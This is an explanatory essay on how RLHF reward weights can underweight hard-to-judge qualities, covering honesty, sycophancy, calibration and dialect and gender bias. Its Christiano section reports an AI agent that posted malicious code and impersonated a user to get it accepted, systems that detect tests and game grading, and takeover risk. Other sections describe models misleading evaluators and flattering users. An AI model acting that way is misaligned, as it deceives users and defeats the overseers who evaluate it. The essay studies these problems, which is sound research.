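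With a fixed budget, only the relative sizes of the index D matter, so Wang and Huang are wrong to state that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever D is above 1. For example, if three equally important qualities have effective weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, they receive 71%, 26% and 3% of the effort. The second quality has an index of 1.5 but gets less than the one-third of the budget it deserves.

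The second axiom has a larger problem. An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality without omitting anything. A single score that adds accuracy and benefit with the right weights has one dimension instead of two, yet a policy that maximizes it divides its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang are right that a single score controls only one direction among many, but nothing is lost if that is the direction people care about. Their proof requires the evaluation to give some qualities no weight at all, which does not follow from the axiom. The distortion is therefore less inevitable than they claim, though a real reward model is unlikely to get every weight exactly right.

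Their most practical proposal is to measure the weights before releasing a model. A developer can do this by changing an answer slightly and seeing how much the reward model's score moves. This is simple for layout but harder for long-term benefit, because the developer first needs answers that are known to differ in benefit, which is as hard for the developer to judge as it was for the raters.

The fifth axiom concerns AI agents. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 33 qualities to evaluate, and one with 100 tools has at least 2,575. A developer who adds two checks per tool could cover up to 61% of the qualities in the first case but only 8% in the second. These percentages count every interaction equally. Testing whether a finished program works may catch errors in dozens of interactions at once, but there is no such test for whether the program was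 worth building.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The size of the loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a policy has 100 units of effort, accuracy and benefit matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 50:50, which gives a total value of 2 × √50, or 14.1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, or 3 to 1, the policy instead maximizes

3 × √(effort on accuracy) + √(effort on benefit)

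With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is divided 90:10. Accuracy rises from 7.1 to 9.5 and benefit falls from 7.1 to 3.2. The total falls by about 11%, to 12.6.

If returns diminish more slowly, with each quality equal to effort raised to the power 0.8, the same weights put 99.6% of the effort into accuracy. Benefit loses about 98% of its value, but the total falls by only about 12% because the gain in accuracy offsets most of that loss. A developer who tracked an overall quality score would see little difference between the two cases, even though benefit loses much more in this one.

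It isn't obvious what the fixed budget corresponds to in a language model. It could be the length of an answer. In a 200-word reply to the savings question, a sentence about interest rates takes the place of a sentence about what happens if the brother never repays. It could also be the computation available for reasoning before the answer, or perhaps the model's capacity to learn. But some qualities use almost none of the budget. Saying "probably" takes one word, and a model that has learned the tax rule can state it correctly in about as many words as an incorrect version would take.

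Budgets also grow. If the policy had 500 units instead of 100 and still put only 10% into benefit, benefit would receive 50 units and return to 7.1. That is far below what the right weights could achieve, but users would find the new model's advice as beneficial as the old model's under an even split. The weights can therefore stay skewed while every quality improves from one generation of models to the next.

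The assumption that each quality needs its own effort is even weaker. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a model in which one part of an output can contribute to several of the features that the reward measures. It also cites the economists' distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes another task harder, and complements, where it makes the other task easier. Checking facts and giving advice that serves the user are probably complements to some extent, since a user who relies on a false tax claim may regret it.

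Suppose each unit of effort on accuracy also improves benefit as much as half a unit of direct effort would. The policy with 3-to-1 weights then puts all 100 units into accuracy. A policy with equal weights would do the same, because effort on accuracy now adds more to the two qualities combined than effort on benefit does, so the unequal weights don't change the allocation. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an omitted quality can "free-ride" on a related one, but say that this only weakens the distortion unless the two are perfectly correlated. In this example it removes the distortion entirely, even though direct effort could still improve benefit on its own.

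### When an underweighted quality improves

The budget model compares a policy with an ideal one, but users are more likely to compare it with the model they had before. By that standard, an underweighted quality may well improve.

Under a divergence penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt vary in accuracy and benefit according to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential of this kind moves it sideways without changing its shape. For a single quality with variance σ² and weight w, the average moves by σ²w/β. For several qualities together, the rule is

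change in the averages = Σw / β

where w is now the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains each quality's variance and records how the qualities vary together. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is ρ, this becomes

change in accuracy = (w₁ + ρ × w₂) / β

change in benefit = (w₂ + ρ × w₁) / β

Each quality changes partly because of its own weight and partly because of the other's weight. The table below shows the results for weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and a penalty of 1. The last column compares the total improvement with that of an equally weighted policy that has drifted as far from the starting model.

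| Correlation between accuracy and benefit | Change in accuracy | Change in benefit | Shortfall in total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.05 | +0.75 | 4% |
| 0 | +0.90 | +0.30 | 11% |
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.15 | 24% |

Benefit has the same low weight in every row but declines only in the last. In general, it declines if the correlation is below −w₂/w₁, which is −1/3 here. Even a quality with no weight improves if it is positively correlated with one that has weight. At a correlation of +0.5, benefit would still rise by 0.45 if the reward model gave it no weight. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, by contrast, omitted attributes end up at their minimum. The results differ because the penalty here keeps the policy close to answers that the starting model would plausibly give.

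The 11% loss in the middle row is the same as in the budget example because the divergence penalty acts as a budget. Drift grows with the square of each change, just as effort in that example grew with the square of each quality.

Stronger optimization widens the gap between accuracy and benefit. Reducing β from 1 to 0.2 multiplies every change by five. With no correlation, accuracy then gains 4.5 standard deviations and benefit gains 1.5. The difference grows from 0.6 to 3, although the ratio is still 3 to 1. At a correlation of −0.5, the fall in benefit grows from 0.15 to 0.75.

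The assumptions are less reliable for changes that large. Answers 4.5 standard deviations above average are extremely rare in the starting model, and the reward model was probably not trained on anything like them. A correlation that holds among ordinary answers may also reverse among extreme ones. For example, correcting a false tax claim makes advice more accurate and more useful, but listing every exception in the tax code makes it more accurate and less useful. Such reversals may help explain why heavy optimization made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse.

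The variation among the starting model's answers matters as much as the weights. If its answers to a prompt differ only half as much in benefit, and benefit is uncorrelated with accuracy, the improvement in benefit falls from 0.30 to 0.075. Training that only reweights existing answers can't do much to improve a quality if all the answers are equally poor in it.

A developer could measure the correlation by having experts judge many answers to the same prompt. A correlation across a whole dataset, such as HelpSteer2's 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, is a poor substitute because it mixes answers to different prompts.

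### Christiano's argument about easily measured goals

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies the concern about measurement to society as a whole. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier than preventing crime.

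Institutions already favor what they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will strengthen this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can. He expects that people will notice problems and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the systems will become too complex for people to correct through their own reasoning, so people will depend on AI trained toward measurable goals to make the corrections. He doesn't expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People may be getting richer even as their deliberation has less and less influence on the future.

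Critics doubted that this would happen unnoticed. One argued that people try a new tool on many problems, see where it fails, and stop using it there. The critic gave the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who developed a powerful method of optimization in the 1940s and used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

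Dantzig's diet came from an objective that omitted some attributes, and it included 500 gallons of vinegar. It did no harm because anyone could see that it was absurd. The objection is therefore convincing for failures that are easy to see. It is less reassuring about advice that leaves a user slightly worse off a year later, since no single answer looks absurd.

The critics also asked why ease of measurement should matter more than limits of machine learning such as a shortage of data. The covariance formula partly supports them. Ease of measurement affects a quality's weight, but the quality's variance and its correlation with other qualities can matter as much.

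Another objection is that training needs cheap, fast feedback in huge quantities, but a company can use slower and more careful checks when it decides whether to keep a model in use. A model trained only on the fast feedback would have had no practice at gaming the careful checks. It might also learn a general habit of following instructions, which wouldn't favor measurable goals. Christiano replied that a habit of doing whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly fits the training data at least as well. Developers also use the careful checks to choose between training methods, so these checks become a target too. Which habit a model learns is an empirical question, and in Wang and Huang's terms it determines λ.

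The essay describes what might happen if attempts at alignment fail. In the discussion below it, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, thought the gradual scenario was unstable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who no longer could would soon lose control altogether.

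The budget and correlation models support a limited version of Christiano's argument. In both, qualities given too little weight usually end up below the level the right weights would have produced, and stronger optimization can widen the gap. But these qualities get steadily worse only if they compete with the measured ones, through either a tight budget or a negative correlation. Bob's case may well involve such competition, because the messages most likely to persuade him could also be the least informative. Neither model covers whether people would notice in time, which is where Christiano and the critics disagree most.

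By November 2026, Christiano was far more worried. He opened that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years," as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, with some risk in the following six to twelve months.

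*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, said RLHF rewards systems for high scores rather than teaching them to help, and that increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, posted malicious code to a public software project, then posed as another user to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. In a later lecture, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano added that AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

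This goes well beyond a bad division of effort and is closer to the second half of the 2019 essay, about systems that seek influence and perform well in training because high scores help them gain it. In the budget and correlation models, the policy responds to the evaluation but never interferes with it. Wang and Huang conjecture that this changes above some level of capability, when a policy gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from improving it. They offer a partial analysis, which they say isn't a proof. Because the budget and correlation models leave out interference, a takeover is no more or less likely if they are right about skewed weights. Behavior like the Claude agent's is more relevant evidence.

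The two problems also call for different remedies. Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his guest's view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Better grading could help with skewed weights. In the correlation example, reducing raters' error rate on benefit from 35% to 25% would raise benefit's weight from 0.3 to 0.5. Even at a correlation of −0.5, benefit would then improve by 0.05 instead of falling by 0.15. This assumes that the policy behaves the same way whether or not anyone is grading it.

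## Honesty: what raters can and cannot check

Honesty has several parts, and raters need different evidence to judge each one. They can check a chatbot's claim about a tax rule by looking it up, but they can't tell from a single answer whether the chatbot says "probably" as often as it should.

### Four parts of honesty

Factual accuracy is the easiest part of honesty to judge. In the savings example, a rater who has a reason to doubt Answer A's false tax claim can check it, given some time and a reliable source.

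An honest answer also expresses the right amount of confidence. If a chatbot describes 100 separate claims as 70% likely, about 70 of them should be true. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. A rater can't judge it from one claim, which is either true or false. Even with 100 claims, a rater could estimate the real rate only to within about nine percentage points. A rater would likewise need records of many similar loans to judge Answer B's doubt about repayment.

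An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Answer A, for example, doesn't mention the risk of losing the money. To notice an omission like this, a rater has to think of something that isn't on the page, and a second answer helps only if it doesn't leave out the same thing.

Finally, an honest chatbot disagrees with users who are wrong. If the user had written that family loans are never taxed, Answer A's false claim would confirm that belief. A rater who shares the belief has no reason to look it up, and one who knows better will choose the honest answer only if they prefer a correction to a pleasant confirmation. When ordinary users compare two answers to their own question, the rater is the same person who holds the mistaken belief.

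### How confident wording hides errors

Raters often miss factual errors that they could have checked. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. When a separate group scored the overall quality of the same answers, refusals lowered the scores the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

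This fits the claim that easily judged qualities get more weight. But a refusal also leaves the user without an answer, so raters may have penalized refusals heavily because they cared more about them, not because refusals were easier to see.

A second experiment separates the two explanations better. Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves:

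| Style of answer | Share with errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most by the researchers' own count. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers. The researchers' count covers at most about 60 answers per style, and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges, but the gap between the two counts for assertive answers is too large to dismiss.

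The crowdworkers shared this bias, so a reward model trained on their judgments would learn to reward confident wording. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although this may be because good answers tend to sound more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still lists raters' preference for confident, fluent answers as a source of bias in reward models.

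### Errors that survive training

One participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. Training may therefore make the remaining errors harder to spot.

Suppose a model's answers contain 10 clumsy errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 10 polished errors, of which they catch 20%. If training corrects every error that raters catch, 1 clumsy error and 8 polished ones remain. The model now makes 9 errors instead of 20, but raters would miss 72% of them, up from 45%. So a rise in the share of errors that raters miss doesn't show that a model has become less honest overall.

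Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, although most people would need about 15 minutes to read each passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task.

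| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so fixing clumsy errors can't explain the rise. The trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and sometimes with selective quotations from the passage. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were more accurate and misled people far less often.

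This experiment now looks much weaker than it did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and the reward unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say it has happened in products that people use. The experiment still shows how unreliable a three-minute check can be, because the evaluators accepted many wrong answers, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

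### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used these features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favored truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

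Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

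People who compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which answer was true. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they were not the users who supposedly held these beliefs.

Optimizing for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. Models repeated the mistake less often when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but Claude 2 repeated it more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

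The 2023 analysis of HH-RLHF did not separate justified from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to assess both the user's claim and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They examined HH-RLHF, votes by ordinary users of the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

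| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's margin may be larger because its voters dislike hearing that they are in the wrong, but the datasets also differ in their questions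 and instructions.

Even perfect raters could produce a reward model that favors agreement. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and raters always prefer agreement with true claims and correction of false ones. Agreement would then win 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would score it log(80/20), or about 1.4 points, higher than correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a model on the three datasets to test it.

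They did test whether rubrics can encourage sycophancy. They had an AI model write rubrics for 20 values that seemed likely to cause it, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." An AI judge then used the rubrics to train a small Llama model. Rubrics that emphasized the values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge and 36.9% for rubrics that emphasized the opposite values. The effect was small, and 20 randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

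### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also learn to hide its uncertainty without any human raters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace some false statements to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once.

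Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know," but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that is 30% confident in its best guess therefore earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by admitting it doesn't know.

If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess made with confidence p earns an average of

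p − (1 − p) × c

A model that is 30% confident in its answer expects to score 0.3 − 0.7c points by guessing, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score as long as the penalty is below 3/7 of a point (about 0.43). On 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would expect 30 points under the usual grading, but −40 if each wrong answer lost a full point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know."

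This distortion comes from an easily scored criterion, not from noisy raters. Even a grader who makes no mistakes can reward overconfidence, because the score depends on correct answers and not on calibration. The same problem arises when developers train a model on right-or-wrong marks, as many now do for mathematics and science.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the confidence level, t, that it needs before answering. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Testers could then check calibration by varying t and seeing whether the model answers and abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues want the most popular benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few separate honesty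 tests would have little influence if the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

The argument shows that guessing maximizes the score, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from this incentive. The remedy also requires questions with known answers, so it could improve a chatbot's confidence about the tax rule but not about whether the brother will repay.

### Does empathy come at the cost of accuracy?

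If raters notice warmth more easily than accuracy, training could increase warmth at the expense of accuracy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes research suggesting that this trade-off is real. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. When users also expressed emotional vulnerability, the warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse false statements, according to PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*. Models trained to sound cold kept their accuracy, which suggests that warmth itself caused the problem.

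Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this in October 2026 in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 chatbot conversations. One version of the data kept the original answers, and another had them rewritten to sound warm. They then tested the models on factual recall and on honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes.

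| Model and test | Before training | After original answers | After warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual recall | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen, factual recall | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek, factual recall | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama, honesty | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| Qwen, honesty | 31% | 63% | 65% |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 68% | 42% | 57% |

Training on the original answers often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss came from the mismatch between casual conversations and the test questions. This is convincing for their data, but warm answers still led to worse factual recall than the original answers in two of the three models.

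They next used 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. In one version every answer was warm, and in the other the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support. Consistently warm training barely affected factual recall, but it reduced honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen, and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. With the varied tone, honesty was 42% in Llama, 51% in Qwen and 62% in DeepSeek. Warmth therefore seems to matter more than the paper's title suggests. However, the honesty test had only 125 questions, and the firm answers may have taught the models to correct users as well as to change their tone.

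The study provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any of this training, all three models already gave the sycophantic answer to more than 93% of the test questions, so the rate could not rise much.

In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. Its score for answers to counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while factual recall fell from 35% to 29% and honesty from 26% to 20%. This was a single training run, and the fall in honesty amounts to about eight questions.

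Empathy and accuracy can also improve together. Shi and colleagues tested the original Llama model with two instructions: one to be direct and avoid emotional language, and one to put accuracy first and warmth second. With the second instruction, its counseling score was 3.78 instead of 3.47, its factual recall was 68% instead of 66%, and its honesty was 85% instead of 50%. But a model may become less accurate as it becomes more empathetic if the reward covers only empathy.

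### Sycophancy and calibration in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages meant to elicit sycophancy. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The rate averaged 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it.

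Adding a short profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The profiles were artificial and the messages were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

The best models have probably improved a great deal since 2023, when Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The two tests are too different to measure the change precisely, and the range of results among the 14 models shows that progress has been uneven. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o as recently as April 2025. The 14 models do not include the strongest ones available in late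 2026.

It is less clear whether calibration has improved. In 2025, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* described models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. The 2026 experiments on sycophancy and empathy did not measure calibration. Progress on sycophancy is weak evidence of better calibration, because a model that readily corrects users can still be too sure of its own answers.

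## Fairness across people and groups

A rater can spot a slur or an insulting stereotype in a single answer. Unequal treatment is usually a pattern across many answers, so a rater who compares two replies to the same person can't see it. Training on such comparisons may remove offensive wording but leave unequal treatment in place.

### Two salaries

Suppose a man and a woman with identical records as marketing managers ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job. The chatbot tells the man to ask for $124,000 and the woman $118,000. Both figures are normal for the job, and both answers give sensible reasons.

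A rater who gets the woman's question compares two answers, perhaps one that suggests $117,000 and one that suggests $119,000. Because the figures are so close, the rater will probably choose on other grounds, such as clarity or tone. Another rater does the same with the man's question. Both do their job well, but the reward model learns nothing about the $6,000 gap, because the gap is between answers to different questions and each rater compares answers to only one.

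Accurate raters could still close the gap without noticing it. If they knew the right figure was $121,000 and always chose the answer closer to it, training would pull both recommendations toward that figure. But few raters know the right salary that precisely, and some questions have no correct answer, such as whether to bargain first for remote work or for stock options.

Real chatbots show this pattern. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent AI models 86,000 queries about salary negotiations. In the larger of their two experiments, four models advised equally qualified candidates whose gender showed only in their names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

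The models also suggested different priorities to women and men. In the smaller experiment, which used open-ended questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement appeared in advice to men. In the larger experiment, the models tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men.

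Even a rater who saw one answer to a man and one to a woman would probably miss the salary gap. In the larger experiment, the gaps were between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations of the recommendations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, the man's figure would be higher in only 54% to 65% of random pairs. Detecting the largest gap reliably would take about 50 answers per gender, and the smallest about 800.

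One objection is that the models may be predicting real preferences, since women may on average care more about flexible work. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who hasn't stated their own preferences is still discrimination. The objection is somewhat plausible for remote work, but it doesn't explain why a woman should ask for less money than a man with the same record.

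The experiments can't show which stage of training produced the gap. It could come from the text that models first learn to imitate, in which case raters didn't cause it but also gave no signal against it.

### Dialect prejudice before and after human feedback

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, suggested that human feedback had improved the visible part of fairness but not a less visible part. The researchers adapted a method linguists use to study how people judge speakers of different dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its translation began "I am so happy."

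The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy." The prompts never mentioned race. They got similar results with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

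To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They measured overt associations by asking about African Americans directly, and covert ones by presenting text in African American English. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Type of association | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
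|---|---|---|
| Overt | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt associations improved greatly from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, while the change in covert associations was not statistically significant. According to the study, human feedback widened the gap between the two, but the gap grew because the overt associations improved. The comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest change in covert prejudice. The two models also differed in ways other than human feedback.

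Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally. This fits the idea that optimization favors values raters can judge easily, because raters can see an insult to African Americans but not a difference in how a model reacts to two dialects. If that explanation is right, feedback failed to remove a prejudice the models had already learned.

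Reward models may add their own bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined how they score African American English. As Haq and Saldías (2026) summarize it in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models were about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and steered conversations toward the English of white Americans.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the *Nature* study are now old, but later tests still find that dialect affects models' ratings. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models from 2024 rated the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave the standard English versions better scores on almost every trait. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for how articulate a tweet seemed, but most gaps were smaller.

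The bias was worse when models judged both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%, although some versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase. Comparing the versions seems to have drawn attention to a difference that should not count, just as comparing answers may draw people's attention to length. This matters most when companies use models to rank people, such as job applicants.

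In side-by-side comparisons, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in also tended to increase the bias. Kondapally and colleagues take this to contradict the 2024 finding that overt prejudice had faded, but the two studies tested different things. A model can describe African Americans favorably when asked about them and still rate a text lower when the text is labeled with their dialect.

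The size of the effect is less certain. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. They asked the models what kind of tenant, neighbor or roommate the speaker would be. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after standard Nigerian English, so the models did not penalize every variety that differed from standard American English.

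These effects were only modestly larger than those from a trivial change, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some opposites also rose together, which doesn't fit a coherent stereotype. For example, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable after text in Nigerian Pidgin. The test also measured word probabilities, and a model with skewed probabilities may still make the same decision about two tenants. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar prejudice outside English.

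Models don't always treat dialect speakers worse. Haq and Saldías tested two models from 2025, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, on 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Some versions of the prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male"), while others put the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals. Writing in dialect cut refusals almost to zero and produced answers slightly closer to the reference text, but also more negative content on sensitive topics.

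Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to the way a user writes. This is plausible, but they used only one artificial phrase per dialect, so other wordings might have different effects.

### Whose judgments count

Treating users unequally is a different problem from giving raters unequal influence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes whom a system serves from whether its objective is right and whether people can check its behavior. A system could do well on the last two and still serve one group at another's expense.

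Suppose 60 of 100 raters think family comes first in the savings question, and 40 think an adviser should protect the user's money. All of them find the choice easy and would choose the same way again. The reward model fits a score difference of log(60/40), or about 0.4, in favor of the family-first answer. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with a penalty of β = 1 makes it give the family-first answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.2, it gives that answer 88% of the time, far more than the 60% of raters who prefer it.

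Majority weighting can occur even when every rater judges easily and consistently. It is useful for questions of fact, where the majority is often right and the minority's errors should have little influence, but for questions of value it reduces the influence of people in the minority who have made no mistake.

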